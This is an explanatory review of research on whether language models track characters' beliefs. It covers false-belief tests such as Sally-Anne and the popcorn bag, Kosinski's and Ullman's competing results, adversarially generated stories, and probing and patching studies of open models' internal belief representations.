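# Internal belief representations and failures on altered false-belief tests in language models

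## False-belief tests and methods for looking inside a language model

Theory of mind is the ability to attribute mental states such as beliefs and desires to others and use them to predict behaviour. Psychologists usually test for it with a false-belief task, a short story in which a character's belief no longer matches reality, followed by a question about what the character thinks or will do. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, pass many of these tests. Kosinski (2023), in *Evaluating Large Language Models in Theory of Mind Tasks*, found that GPT-4 did about as well as six-year-old children. But small changes to the stories have made models fail, as Ullman (2023) showed with the earlier GPT-3.5 in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*. Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track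 Beliefs*, and others before them have found information about characters' beliefs in the numbers a model computes while producing an answer. Researchers disagree about how to explain these results. Models might have mechanisms specialised for reasoning about other minds, or they might have memorised the usual stories and their endings. Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026), in *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms*, weigh both explanations against a third, that models use general-purpose computations that would work equally well for a photograph or a piece of computer code.

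### The two classic stories

The term "theory of mind" comes from Premack and Woodruff (1978), who asked whether a chimpanzee attributes mental states to others. They called this ability a theory because nobody can observe mental states directly, and because inferring them yields predictions about what others will do. In *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models*, Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025) point out that the phrase now covers both the fact that people attribute mental states and the particular computation by which they do it. A model could therefore match people in attributing mental states while using a very different computation.

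According to *A Systematic Review on the Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025), most research on machine theory of mind has used false-belief tests, usually with one of two stories.

In the *unexpected transfer* task, Sally puts a chocolate in her basket and leaves the room. While she is away, Anne moves the chocolate to a box. Children are then asked where Sally will look for it when she comes back. Four-year-olds tend to answer correctly that she will look in the basket, while younger children tend to name the box, where the chocolate really is.

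In the *unexpected contents* task, a container holds something other than what its label or packaging suggests. Psychologists often use a tube of Smarties with a pencil inside. In Kosinski's text version, a bag labeled "chocolate" is full of popcorn. Sam, who has never seen the bag before, reads the label without looking inside, so she thinks the bag contains chocolate.

Each story involves two conflicting beliefs. The protagonist belief is what the main character believes (basket, chocolate). The oracle belief is what an all-knowing reader would believe (box, popcorn), which in these tests matches reality.

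The test works only if Sally's belief is false. If Anne had left the chocolate in the basket, anyone who knew it was there and knew that Sally wanted it could predict that she would go to the basket, without considering what she believed. Once Anne moves the chocolate, a prediction based on its location differs from one based on Sally's belief. *Two reasons to abandon the false belief task* (Bloom and German, 2000) credits this argument to the philosopher Daniel Dennett, among others.

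Bloom and German nonetheless wanted psychologists to stop treating the task as a test of theory of mind. To pass, a child must follow two characters, realise that Sally could not have seen the switch, remember both locations, and understand that the question is where Sally *will* look, not where she should. A child can fail at any of these and still understand a good deal about other minds. They therefore thought that little could be concluded from a failure, whereas a success by a two-year-old or a chimpanzee would be a major finding.

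That asymmetry is less reliable for language models than for two-year-olds or chimpanzees, because false-belief stories are common in the models' training text. A model may therefore answer correctly by recalling a similar story. *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans* (Strachan, Albergo and colleagues, 2024) reports that GPT-4 performed at or above human level on false-belief tests. The debate is mostly about how a model reaches the correct answer.

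### True-belief controls

Kosinski had a research assistant write new stories, which makes word-for-word recall less likely. But a model could still pass every false-belief story simply by assuming that the protagonist is always wrong, or by always giving the outdated answer.

A true-belief control catches this. It is a matched story in which the character knows about the change, or in which nothing changes after all, so that belief and reality agree. Kosinski wrote three for each false-belief story. Recast for Sally and Anne, they look like this, with the results that three mindless rules would produce:

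| Story | Chocolate is in | Sally will look in | Rule: name the real place | Rule: name the first place | Rule: name the place where it is not |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anne moves it while Sally is away | box | basket | wrong | right | right |
| Anne moves it while Sally watches | box | box | right | wrong | wrong |
| Anne moves it and later tells Sally | box | box | right | wrong | wrong |
| Anne takes it out and puts it back | basket | basket | right | right | wrong |

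No rule passes all four. The last control does not catch a model that always names the first place, which is one reason to use more than one control. In the corresponding controls for the popcorn bag, Sam looks inside before reading the label, the label is correct, or a cousin phones to tell her what is in the bag.

Kosinski also reversed every story, swapping popcorn with chocolate or basket with box, in case a model favoured one of the words. This made eight stories per task, each with two prompts, one about reality and one about the character's belief. A model had to get all 16 prompts right to earn credit for the task. A model guessing at random between the two words would do this about once in 65,536 attempts.

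Including the controls greatly lowered the scores of older models. GPT-3-davinci-003, released in November 2022, solved 60% of the tasks when only the false-belief stories counted, but 20% when it also had to pass the controls. GPT-4 solved 75% with the controls included. Pang, Pang and colleagues (2025) accept in *Do large language models have a theory of mind?* that such controls rule out simple heuristics, but they want researchers to test other explanations too, such as associative learning.

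A perturbation is a small change to a test story that may leave the right answer the same or reverse it in a way people find obvious. One kind is the true-belief control. Another is Ullman's transparent bag, which lets Sam see the popcorn, so the label should no longer mislead her.

### Scoring an answer

At each step, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text. Testers can therefore end the story with an unfinished sentence, such as one about Sam phoning a friend that stops after "she has found a bag full of", and compare the probabilities of "chocolate" and "popcorn". Kosinski estimated these probabilities for GPT-4 by generating 1,000 completions at a temperature (the randomness setting) of 1. On the original story, "chocolate" came up every time. When Sam had looked inside the bag first, "popcorn" came up in 88.5% of completions and "chocolate" in the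 other 11.5%. This counts as a pass, but a less secure one than the score alone would suggest.

For the main results, Kosinski set the temperature to its minimum and scored the first word of the response. This method is quick but a little crude. In a story about a detective and a container of bullets or pills, the completion "valuable evidence" would count as wrong, although it isn't obviously a mistake about anyone's beliefs.

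The other common method gives the model a list of options and records which one it chooses. This makes answers easy to mark, but the options can give away the correct one. Hu and colleagues warn that if the correct option tends to share more words with the question than the others do, a model can pick it for that reason alone.

### The parts of a transformer

Almost all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits its input into tokens, which may be words, parts of words or punctuation marks. In an example from *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026), "unhappiness" becomes "un", "h" and "appiness". The model converts each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers.

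The running vector at each word position is the residual stream. Every layer reads from it and adds to it:

new vector = old vector + attention output + feed-forward output

Attention moves information between positions, while the feed-forward part works on one position at a time. Because layers add to the stream, a much later layer can still read what an early layer wrote at the word "coffee". After the final layer, the model turns the vector at the last position into a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A standard formula converts the logits into probabilities. Only the differences between logits affect these probabilities, and a token whose logit is 2.3 higher than another's is about ten times as probable.

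Attention happens in many small units called attention heads. At each position, a head computes a query, a vector that roughly describes what to look for, and compares it with another vector, the key, at each earlier position and at its own. The better the match, the more the head copies of that position's value, a third vector, into the current position. Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, an open model from Alibaba used in several of the studies on belief tracking, has 48 layers with 40 heads each, or 1,920 heads.

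Activations are the numbers that a model computes internally at a given layer and word position. Outside researchers can record them only if they have a copy of the model. OpenAI has not made GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 available to download, so studies of internal belief tracking use open models such as Qwen and Meta's Llama. Many of the best-known passes and failures on false-belief tests come from models whose activations independent researchers cannot record.

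### Probing, steering and patching

A story from Prakash and colleagues is small enough to show how all three methods work. Bob fills an opaque bottle with beer, and Carla fills an opaque cup with coffee. One version goes on to state that Bob can observe Carla's actions, another that he cannot. The question is what Bob believes the cup contains, and the instructions tell the model to answer "unknown" if he has no belief about it. The right answers are "coffee" and "unknown". (Bob is ignorant in the second version and not mistaken, so this is a simpler case than Sally's.)

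In **probing**, the experimenter runs the model on a few hundred such stories with different names and drinks, records the activations at some layer and position, and labels each story according to whether Bob could see. A linear probe is a classifier trained to predict this label from the activations. It multiplies each number in the activation vector by a weight, adds up the results, and predicts "Bob knows" if the total exceeds a threshold. If the probe does well on stories it wasn't trained on, the activations at that layer and position contain the information in a form that a weighted sum can extract. Repeating this at every layer shows where the information becomes available.

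Even a highly accurate probe might be detecting a word rather than Bob's ignorance, because his ignorance always goes with the word "cannot" in the toy stories. Stories that convey the same fact in other words ("Bob was in the cellar") would help to show which one the probe detects. A probe can also pick out a pattern that no later layer uses. Keller and Eisenmann describe a classifier that could tell true statements from false ones with 94% accuracy from the layer 12 activations of Llama-3-8B, a small model. They conclude that the model itself is determining the truth by that layer, even when it then outputs something false. That goes further than the evidence, since the classifier's accuracy doesn't show that the model uses the pattern the classifier found.

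In **steering**, the experimenter changes the model's activations while it reads a story. A common method is to average the activations over stories in which Bob can see, then subtract the average over stories in which he cannot. The resulting vector points from ignorance towards knowledge. Adding it during a "cannot observe" story may change the answer from "unknown" to "coffee", and subtracting it during a "can observe" story may do the reverse. Sahin and colleagues steer attention heads in both directions. They compare the effect with that of a random vector of the same length, because a large enough change in any direction can disturb an answer.

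If the edit changes the answer and the random vector doesn't, later parts of the model respond to that direction. It is less certain what the direction represents, because the two sets of toy stories differ both in what Bob knows and in the word the model is about to produce. The vector may do little more than make the model output "coffee". The remedy is to compare stories that differ in the belief but share an answer. For example, Sally might miss a move from the basket to the box in one story and watch a move from the box to the basket in the other. She will look in the basket in both stories, but her belief is false only in the first.

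In **activation patching**, the experimenter runs the model on both versions of Bob's story and saves the activations from the "can observe" run. During the "cannot observe" run, the experimenter swaps in the saved activations at one place, such as the output of a single head or the residual stream at a single word. The rest of the run proceeds as normal. If the answer switches to "coffee", something in those activations determines whether the model treats Bob as informed. If the answer doesn't change, the experimenter tries the next place.

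Sahin and colleagues score each head by how far the patch moves the logits. For the toy case the formula would be:

score = (coffee − unknown, after the patch) − (coffee − unknown, before the patch)

If "unknown" led by 3 before the patch and "coffee" leads by 1 after it, the score is 1 − (−3) = 4. Prakash and colleagues instead count how often, across 80 pairs of stories, the patched model gives the answer their hypothesis predicts.

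To show that a component carries a particular role, such as marking which character came first, and not just that it matters, the experimenter must use the hypothesis to predict what answer the model will give when that one thing is swapped. Prakash and colleagues built some of their story pairs so that the predicted answer is a third drink, which the model would not give for either story without the patch. When the model gives that answer, the patch cannot simply have carried over the other story's answer. They ran these experiments only on stories that the model already answered correctly, so their results describe how the parts work together when the model succeeds. An altered story that the model gets wrong would need its own patching experiments.

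## The case that small changes expose a lack of belief reasoning

Sceptics about theory of mind in language models rely mainly on altered stories. They argue that if a model passes the popcorn test but still answers "chocolate" when the bag is transparent, it probably passed the original for reasons that have little to do with beliefs. The argument developed in 2023 as a reply to Michal Kosinski, a psychologist at Stanford University. It first relied on eight hand-written stories, and later work used a program to search for stories that a given model will fail.

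### Kosinski's claim and his dilemma

Kosinski (2023), in *Theory of Mind May Have Spontaneously Emerged in Large Language Models*, gave nine models 40 newly written false-belief stories. GPT-1 and GPT-2 solved almost none of them. A January 2022 version of GPT-3 solved 70%. The November 2022 version, which he called GPT-3.5 and, in a later paper, GPT-3-davinci-003, solved 17 of the 20 unexpected contents stories and all 20 unexpected transfer stories, or 92.5% overall. He said this matched the performance of nine-year-old children, but the comparison was rough. In February 2023 he matched a score of 70% to seven-year-olds, and in a revision the next month he matched it to six-year-olds.

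Nobody had set out to give these models theory of mind, and their scores rose with each generation. Kosinski therefore suggested that something like theory of mind had emerged as a by-product of learning language. Text is full of characters with different beliefs, so keeping track of those beliefs would help a model predict text.

He had tried to rule out simpler explanations. The popcorn story mentions popcorn and chocolate equally often, so counting words doesn't help. When he shuffled the words of the story 10,000 times, GPT-3.5 gave the right pattern of answers only 3% of the time, compared with 11% for a transfer story about a cat.

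He also fed the cat story to the model one sentence at a time, adding a scene in which John puts the cat in a basket and Mark moves it to a box while John is in the room. When Mark moved the cat, the probability that John would look in the basket fell from 80% to 10%. It rose again when John put the cat back, and stayed high when Mark moved the cat again while John was away. GPT-3.5 was evidently not just naming the place where John had last put the cat. But this was only one story, and the February 2023 version of the paper had no true-belief controls for the full set.

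Kosinski then offered two possible explanations. The models may have found an unknown regularity in language that lets them solve the stories without theory of mind. If so, people might be using it too, and decades of research with these tests would need to be re-examined. Otherwise, the tests are valid, and a model that passes them has the ability they measure. Kosinski favoured the second explanation.

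### Ullman's eight alterations

Ullman, a psychologist at Harvard University, took the popcorn story and the cat story and changed each in four ways. He tested GPT-3.5 on the altered stories with Kosinski's set-up and looked at the same probabilities.

Each story came with two prompts for the model to complete. In the bag story, one prompt was "She believes that the bag is full of". The other described Sam's delight at finding the bag and stopped after "She loves eating". Kosinski had added this indirect prompt because the word "believes" might hint that Sam is mistaken. In the cat story, one prompt was about where John thinks the cat is and the other about where he will look for it. On the unaltered stories, GPT-3.5 gave the correct answer with probabilities of 99% and 82% on the bag prompts and 98% on both cat prompts.

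The table shows how probable GPT-3.5 made the old answer after each change, when it was no longer right.

| Change to the story | Old answer | "Believes" or "thinks" prompt | "Loves eating" or "will look" prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| The bag is made of transparent plastic | chocolate | 95% | 36% |
| Sam cannot read | chocolate | 98% | 78% |
| A trusted friend has told Sam about the popcorn | chocolate | 97% | 81% |
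| Sam filled the bag and wrote the label herself | chocolate | 87% | 63% |
| The cat's containers are see-through | chest | 94% | 90% |
| The cat sits on the containers, not in them | basket | 97% | 74% |
| Mark phones John to say he is going to move the cat | basket | 97% | 94% |
| The question is about Mark, who moved the cat | basket | 99% | 54% |

Some of the stories go further than the table suggests. The friend tells Sam to ignore the label, and the text adds that Sam believes her friend. Ullman wrote the story about Sam's own label because he had noticed that GPT-3.5's answers strongly favoured the label whenever a story ended with Sam reading it. He wanted an extreme case, so in it Sam has just filled the bag with popcorn herself. With the see-through containers (a glass chest and a plastic box), the error persisted when John looked carefully around the room. It also persisted when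 the containers were opaque but the cat's tail stuck out of the box.

The old answer was more probable on 15 of the 16 prompts. The exception was the indirect prompt for the transparent bag, where "popcorn" led "chocolate" by 58% to 36%. Ullman had at first reported a failure there too, but later traced it to an accidental extra space before "Sam finds the bag" in his prompt. With that space, the probability of "chocolate" was 53%. The correction removes one of his 16 results, but it also shows that a single extra space could shift a probability by 17 percentage points. A narrow lead on a single prompt, such as the 54% for Mark, is therefore weak evidence either way. The figures above 90% are much less vulnerable to this problem.

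On the "believes" and "thinks" prompts, most of the changes hardly affected the answer. On the other prompts, the transparent bag lowered the probability of "chocolate" from 82% to 36%, and asking about Mark lowered that of "basket" from 98% to 54%. So GPT-3.5 responded to some of the changes, though usually too little to reverse the answer.

The eight stories are not equally good tests. If Sam can neither read the label nor see into the bag, she has no particular reason to think it contains popcorn. The sensible answer is that she doesn't know, but a prompt that begins "She believes that the bag is full of" makes that answer hard to give. Ullman asks only that the model not answer "chocolate", which is fair, but answering "chocolate" here is a less clear failure than the errors on the other stories.

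The cat stories have another problem. Kosinski's original ended with the sentence "He doesn't know what happened in the room when he was away", and Ullman kept it or a version of it in all four. In the see-through version, the sentence is literally consistent with the story, because John can see where the cat is now without knowing what happened earlier, but a reader might take it as a clear hint that he is mistaken. In the phone call story, it nearly contradicts the plot, because Mark told John about the move in advance and John believed him. In the last story, it becomes "They don't know" what happened while "they" were away, which could be read, oddly, as saying that Mark doesn't know what he himself did.

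This ambiguity doesn't affect the bag stories, which never contained the sentence. The story in which Sam fills the bag and writes the label is probably the least ambiguous of the eight, since it is hard to think of a reading in which she expects chocolate. GPT-3.5 still gave "chocolate" a probability of 87%. Ullman tried more cases than he lists, so his results show that such failures exist but are weak evidence of how common they were.

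### Why a few failures might outweigh many passes

Ullman argues that the eight failures and 37 passes should not be weighed by counting them. Suppose a machine correctly answers 100 questions such as 5 × 5 and 3 × 7. Someone claims it has learned to multiply, while others suspect it has memorised the answers. It then fails completely on 213 × 261. Its average score would still be over 99%, but the one failure is more informative than the 100 successes, because a general method of multiplying would also work on longer numbers.

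Bloom and German weighted children's passes and failures in nearly the opposite way to Ullman. Ullman's weighting suits a language model better, because the model may pass by recalling similar stories. But a model, like a child, can also fail for reasons other than the one under test. A person who knows how to multiply can get 213 × 261 wrong by forgetting to carry a digit. You can usually tell the difference from the kind of error. The correct product is 55,593, so someone who answers 55,493 has probably slipped while using a sound method, while someone who answers 21 has no method. The model's errors in Ullman's tests look more like the second kind, at least on the "believes" and "thinks" prompts. After the story was changed, the model still gave the answer to the familiar version with almost the same probability as before.

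That is good evidence that GPT-3.5 had no reliable way to work out what Sam believes, but weaker evidence that its problem was specific to belief. The transparent bag test also requires understanding that Sam can see what is inside the bag, and Ullman accepts that the mistake about a cat *on* a basket may reflect poor understanding of the scene or of spatial relations.

Ullman expected later models to pass his alterations, so he also gave an answer to Kosinski's dilemma that would still hold if they did. He argued that one can trust the tests for people and still distrust a machine that passes them, because people judge whether someone has a mind partly by what they know about how the behaviour was produced. For example, a stranger who wishes you a nice day deserves a reply, but a motion detector that plays a recording of the same words does not. Children receive far less language than models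 do, and there is reason to think they are built differently, so passing the same test can mean different things for a child and a model.

Hu, Ullman and colleagues give a similar example from the mirror test, in which an experimenter puts a red dot on an animal's forehead and watches whether the animal touches its own head when it sees its reflection. An engineer could program a robot to touch its forehead whenever it detects a red dot. Nobody would have to conclude from this that the robot recognises itself, or that the test is useless for children and apes.

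These examples do refute the dilemma, which assumes that a test must measure the same thing in everyone who takes it. They don't show that a language model resembles the robot. An engineer wrote the robot's rule and can read it, but nobody wrote the rules GPT-3.5 uses to complete a story. If what counts is the procedure behind an answer, someone has to find out what it is, and Ullman had only the model's outputs. He thought people should meanwhile presume strongly against theory of mind in machines, because people are quick to see minds where there are none.

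### Ullman's changes on a larger scale

Kosinski later objected that Ullman had altered only two of the 40 stories. Shapira, Levy and colleagues (2023), in *Clever Hans or Neural Theory of Mind?*, applied the same changes wherever they fitted across the set. Clever Hans was a horse that appeared to do arithmetic but was picking up subtle hints from its owner. One researcher wrote each altered story and another checked it. With the originals and some true-belief versions, the set had 183 examples, 110 about contents and 73 about transfers. The models saw one solved example from a different set of stories, to show them the format, and then chose from a list of answers.

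GPT-4 answered 97.5% of the belief questions correctly on Kosinski's original transfer stories, but 0% both when the containers were transparent and when the object was on the containers rather than in them. A model choosing at random between two places would get about half of such questions right, so GPT-4 was systematically giving the wrong answer. It did better when someone told the character about the move (83.3%) and when the question was about the person who had moved the object (68.8%).

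An older model, GPT-3-davinci-002, did better than GPT-4 on several of the altered stories. It scored 66.7% with transparent containers, 71.4% with "on" and 93.8% on questions about the person who had moved the object. But the newer models did better on the unaltered stories. If GPT-4 had improved because it was better at working out beliefs in general, its scores on the altered stories should also have risen, or at least not collapsed. Shapira and colleagues take this pattern as a sign that the models rely on shallow shortcuts.

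The contents stories showed the same result, but less strongly. Nearly all models from davinci-002 onwards did well when the label was correct. GPT-4 and ChatGPT-3.5 did substantially worse than earlier models when the character had written the label or could not read it.

These percentages come from small samples. If all 20 of Kosinski's transfer stories are among the 73 examples, then 53 remain for four kinds of change, or about 13 stories each. The difference between 93.8% and 68.8% could reflect only a few answers, though a drop from 71.4% to zero is harder to attribute to chance. Shapira and colleagues also accept that parts of their material may be ambiguous, which is a fair concern for stories modelled on Ullman's.

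They also tested ChatGPT-3.5 on ToMi, a collection of more than 1,000 computer-generated transfer stories, some of which leave out or repeat information. It answered only 46% of the false-belief questions correctly, which is close to guessing. Always answering as if the character were wrong would have produced a high score. If the model has this habit, it seems to depend on the story resembling the usual script.

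Shapira and colleagues draw a stronger conclusion than Ullman does. In their view, a model that fails at least one theory-of-mind task does not have theory of mind in general, while success on one task proves nothing. The second claim is reasonable, but the first is too strict, since adults often make mistakes about other people's beliefs. *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans* reports that 757 human participants failed half of a set of alterations like Ullman's, so the same rule would deny them theory of mind too. The evidence supports Shapira and colleagues' more modest claim that the models' ability was not robust.

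They also object to Kosinski's claim that the ability "emerged". To show this, someone would have to rule out that the models learned from descriptions of the tests online, from related datasets or from users typing the tests in. Only OpenAI could check, because it had not released the training data.

### Searching for stories that a model fails

Ullman chose not to publish a program for producing more alterations. He worried that developers would train models on its output, and that the models would then pass such tests without anyone knowing what they had learned. Sclar, Yu and colleagues (2024) built such a program, ExploreToM, in *Explore Theory-of-Mind*. It writes stories of up to 15 actions, such as entering a room, moving an apple, salting it or telling someone about it. After each action, it updates a record of what every character knows. The correct answers come from this record,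 so no language model has to supply them.

The program can also let a character watch an action in secret, or miss one while distracted by a phone, without the other characters realising. In earlier generated tests, if two people witnessed an event, each always knew that the other had seen it.

ExploreToM looks for difficult stories with a standard search method called A*. It gives each unfinished story a score:

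f = g + h

Here *g* is the proportion of questions about the story so far that the target model answers correctly, and *h* is a small penalty for stories that are unlikely to meet the experimenter's conditions, such as having exactly three characters. The program estimates *h* by trying 50 random continuations and multiplying the proportion that miss the conditions by 0.1. If the model gets 40% of the questions right and half of the continuations miss the conditions, f = 0.40 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.45. The program adds three actions at a time and favours stories with low scores, so it keeps building on stories that the model is already getting wrong.

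The results that attracted most attention are accuracies of 9% for GPT-4o and 0% for Llama-3.1-70B. Each is that model's lowest of 18 scores, one for each set of permitted actions with and without secret or distracted witnesses. GPT-4o scored 9% on stories in which characters move objects between containers and between rooms. Llama scored 0% on stories in which characters move objects between containers and there are secret or distracted witnesses, and 18% without such witnesses. When the characters' main activity was private conversation, GPT-4o scored 77% and Llama 75%.

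Sclar and colleagues also drew a random sample of 1,000 questions from the stories built against each model. GPT-4o scored 61% on its sample, and Llama scored 57% on its own. These scores are better summaries than 9% and 0%, but they are still poor for a test that includes many yes-or-no questions.

Even so, none of these figures estimates how often the models would fail on an ordinary story. The program kept stories because the model had answered questions about them incorrectly, and Sclar and colleagues then reported the model's accuracy on those same stories. Selecting stories this way can produce a low score for almost any model. Testing a model on stories selected against a different one shows part of this effect. GPT-4o scored 61% on the stories built against it, compared with 68% on those built against Llama and 74% on those built against Mixtral, an open model from the French company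 Mistral. Some of the difficulty therefore carries over from one model to another, and some comes from selecting stories against the model being tested.

Sclar and colleagues had a reason not to use random stories. When they generated stories at random from the basic actions, at least 78% did not require theory of mind, because all the characters ended up believing the same things. But they could have kept the stories in which the characters' beliefs differ without also selecting for ones that models fail.

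ExploreToM's stories are less ambiguous than Ullman's. In a check of 100 questions about 12 of the bare stories, human answers matched the program's 99% of the time. The stories are terse, and when Llama rewrote them as natural prose, models' average accuracy rose by 12 percentage points to 61%. Part of that gain may be spurious, because the rewrites sometimes stated outright what a character knew.

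The finding that most weakens the sceptical argument is that GPT-4o and Llama did worse on ExploreToM questions where the answer is the same for every character. If Anne, Beth and Charles all know that Anne is in the kitchen, for example, a model only has to follow the events to answer correctly. GPT-4o got 37% of these questions right, compared with 58% of those where the characters' beliefs differ. For Llama the figures were 31% and 49%. Much of the failure on ExploreToM therefore comes from losing track of events. A model that loses track of where an object is will also make mistakes about who knows where it is, so its low score is poor evidence that it specifically can't reason about beliefs.

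ExploreToM also supported Ullman's worry about generators. Sclar and colleagues trained a small Llama model on 79,700 questions with their stories and answers, and its score on ToMi rose from 68% to 95%. On Hi-ToM, a test that includes questions about what one character thinks another thinks, it rose from 30% to 59%. On FANToM, a test with much longer texts, it stayed below 1%. The scores alone don't show whether the model learned to follow beliefs but struggled with the longer texts, as Sclar and colleagues suggest, or learned the structure of short stories about moved objects.

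### Kosinski's stricter tests

Kosinski posted seven versions of his paper between February 2023 and November 2024, and it was published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2024. His claim became more cautious over the revisions. In the published abstract, he calls it an "intriguing possibility" that a "ToM-like ability" has emerged.

Kosinski made the tests much harder to pass. He reworded the stories on reviewers' advice, and a model now earned credit for a task only if it also passed the true-belief controls, where the character is not mistaken. This scoring incorporates part of Ullman's argument, since a correct answer about a false belief no longer counts if the model gives the same answer when the belief is true. But Kosinski still reports an average across stories.

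The new results largely proved Ullman right about the model he tested. By Kosinski's later count, GPT-3-davinci-003 had solved 90% of the original tasks. Rewording the tasks lowered its score to 60%, and the controls lowered it further to 20%, below the average for three-year-olds. One of Kosinski's changes to the wording was to remove the sentence about John not knowing what had happened. That sentence had made Ullman's versions ambiguous, and it had probably made the original easier because it came close to stating that John was ignorant.

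GPT-4 held up far better, falling from 95% on the original stories to 75% with both the rewording and the controls. It solved 90% of the contents tasks but only 60% of the transfer tasks. Kosinski argues that a model reciting a remembered ending could not keep changing its answer to suit each control. He also notes that models' scores on the two kinds of task have a correlation of 0.98, and suggests that a single ability lies behind both. That inference is weak because his 11 models run from GPT-1 to GPT-4, and scores on almost any two language tasks would rise together over that range.

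He also answered Ullman directly, arguing that a few tasks a model cannot solve don't prove that there are none it can solve, or reveal the proportion of each. This is a good reply to anyone who infers from eight failures that a model never tracks beliefs. It is a weaker reply to the multiplication argument, which is about how the model produced its correct answers and doesn't depend on the proportion of tasks it can solve.

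His stronger reply is that GPT-3-davinci-003 may have failed the transparent bag test because it didn't understand transparency. Psychologists once found, similarly, that disadvantaged children failed an item on an intelligence test because they didn't know the word "regatta". This could also explain the failures with see-through containers, but not those with Sam's own label or the friend's advice, which don't involve transparency. Hu and colleagues make a related concession that adversarial examples can shift a test from theory of mind towards general reasoning.

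Only two of Ullman's eight stories, the trusted friend and the phone call, have close counterparts in the new controls, and even these differ in the order of events. Ullman's friend speaks before Sam reads the label, whereas Kosinski's version has a cousin phone afterwards, so the true information comes last. The order could matter because late labels swayed GPT-3.5's answers. In Kosinski's popcorn example, GPT-4 answered "popcorn" 99.6% of the time when the cousin's call came last, and 88.5% when Sam looked inside and then read the label. This is only one story, but the difference is in the direction we would expect from Ullman's observation.

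Kosinski's battery contains no transparent containers, no illiterate characters, no cat on a basket and no question about the person who moved it. In July 2025, eight months after its publication, Pang and colleagues were still calling for a test with a transparent container. They argued that a model that wrongly inferred a false belief in such a test had probably learned the task from explicit training, and they wanted stories with radically different patterns, not just new names and objects. Shapira and colleagues had already given GPT-4 transfer stories with transparent containers in 2023, and it failed them. The GPT-4 version they tested was about three months older than the one that scored 75% on Kosinski's battery.

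## The case that decodable beliefs show real tracking

Ullman could examine only GPT-3.5's outputs. Other researchers have decoded characters' beliefs from open models, or changed the models' answers by editing activations. They take this as evidence that models keep track of beliefs and do not just repeat the endings of familiar stories. Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024) at Peking University make the fullest version of this case, using the same set of stories to decode beliefs and to change answers.

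### An early comparison with human neurons

The idea of looking for beliefs inside a model came partly from brain research. In 2021 a team including Mohsen Jamali and Ziv Williams, of Massachusetts General Hospital, published recordings of single neurons in people's prefrontal cortex during a false-belief task. Of 212 neurons, 49 (23%) changed their firing rate depending on whether a character's belief was true or false. Jamali said in the Harvard Gazette's *Single neurons linked to social reasoning identified for first time* (2021) that each neuron encodes different bits of information and that together they give a detailed picture of what someone else believes.

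Jamali, Williams and Cai (2023), in *Unveiling theory of mind in large language models*, then gave nearly the same stories to open models such as Falcon and LLaMA. In one false-belief story, Ned photographs an apple on a tree and leaves before the wind blows it to the ground. In the matched true-belief story, he sees it fall. The researchers tested whether each number in the activation vector differed between true-belief and false-belief stories. At the best layer of Falcon-40b, 6.3% of the numbers differed. A classifier that used all the numbers in the vector told the two kinds of story apart 81% of the time. When the researchers shuffled the words of the stories, accuracy fell to an average of 55% across the models.

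The paper's claim of a "striking resemblance" to the human brain is generous, because any network that registers the difference between the two kinds of story will contain some units whose values differ. The classifier also learned only to tell the two kinds of story apart, not to identify what Ned believed, and a phrase such as "is unaware" could be enough for that. Shuffling the words keeps "unaware" but destroys the sentence that says who was unaware of what. The models averaged 52% on the false-belief questions, where guessing would give 50%.

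### The milk pitcher stories

Zhu and colleagues used a better set of stories, taken from a test called BigToM. *Understanding Social Reasoning in Language Models with Language Models* (Gandhi, Fränken and colleagues, 2023) introduced the test, which is built from a template. In each story, a character wants something, does something and forms a belief. An event then changes the situation, and a last sentence can state whether the character noticed. GPT-4 filled in 200 copies of the template, and Gandhi and colleagues combined each copy's sentences in 25 ways to make 5,000 test questions.

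In the example both papers use, a barista called Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk for a customer's cappuccino. A coworker who didn't hear the order swaps it for almond milk. The story ends by stating whether Noor sees the swap.

BigToM has three main tasks. In *Forward Belief*, the model must infer what Noor believes is in the pitcher, and in *Forward Action*, it must predict what she will do. In *Backward Belief*, the story describes what she does next but not whether she saw the swap, and the model must infer what she believed. This is the hardest of the three, and people answered only 82% of the true-belief questions and 72% of the false-belief ones correctly. Gandhi and colleagues, like Kosinski, give credit for a false-belief answer only if the model also gets the matched true-belief story right.

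The stories are less ambiguous than Ullman's because the last sentence states what Noor saw. The model also doesn't have to infer from the circumstances what a character can perceive, as it does in Ullman's stories. Gandhi and colleagues regard mistakes about transparent containers as mistakes about perception rather than belief. They report that GPT-4 makes fewer of them when the story adds that the character can see through the container.

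Zhu and colleagues followed each story with a statement about the pitcher. Each of the four combinations of story and statement has two labels. The oracle label records whether the statement is true, and the protagonist label records whether Noor would think it is true.

| End of the story | Statement: the pitcher contains | Oracle label | Protagonist label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noor sees the swap | almond milk | true | true |
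| Noor sees the swap | oat milk | false | false |
| Noor does not see the swap | almond milk | true | false |
| Noor does not see the swap | oat milk | false | true |

### What the probes found

Zhu and colleagues gave these texts to Mistral-7B-Instruct, a small open model, without asking it anything. They recorded the output of each of its 1,024 attention heads at the last token. For every head they trained one linear probe to predict the oracle label and another to predict the protagonist label, using logistic regression:

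p = σ(x · w + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here *x* is the list of numbers from the head, *w* is a list of weights and *b* is a constant. The function σ turns the total into a probability between 0 and 1, so a total of 0 becomes 50% and a total of 2 becomes 88%. Training adjusts *w* and *b* to make the probabilities fit the labels.

Many heads encoded the oracle belief, in nearly every part of the model except the first layers. The ten best averaged 97% to 98% accuracy on stories kept out of the probes' training. For the protagonist belief, most heads did no better than guessing, but the paper's central finding is that a small group in the middle layers scored over 80%. When Zhu and colleagues repeated the training on 100 random splits of the data, the ten best heads for the protagonist belief, all in layer 10, averaged between 76.5% and 78.3%. The figure of over 80% is probably a little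 too high by chance, since it comes from picking the best of 1,024 heads.

The oracle result is the less interesting of the two because the oracle label depends only on the statement. Almond milk is the true answer whether or not Noor saw the swap, so a probe needs no information about her. It still needs some signal that the statement fits the end of the story, since other stories are about mangoes or fishing nets. Zhu and colleagues describe this as the model's own belief, but that is an extra assumption, because a signal that the statement matches whichever state came last would produce the same labels.

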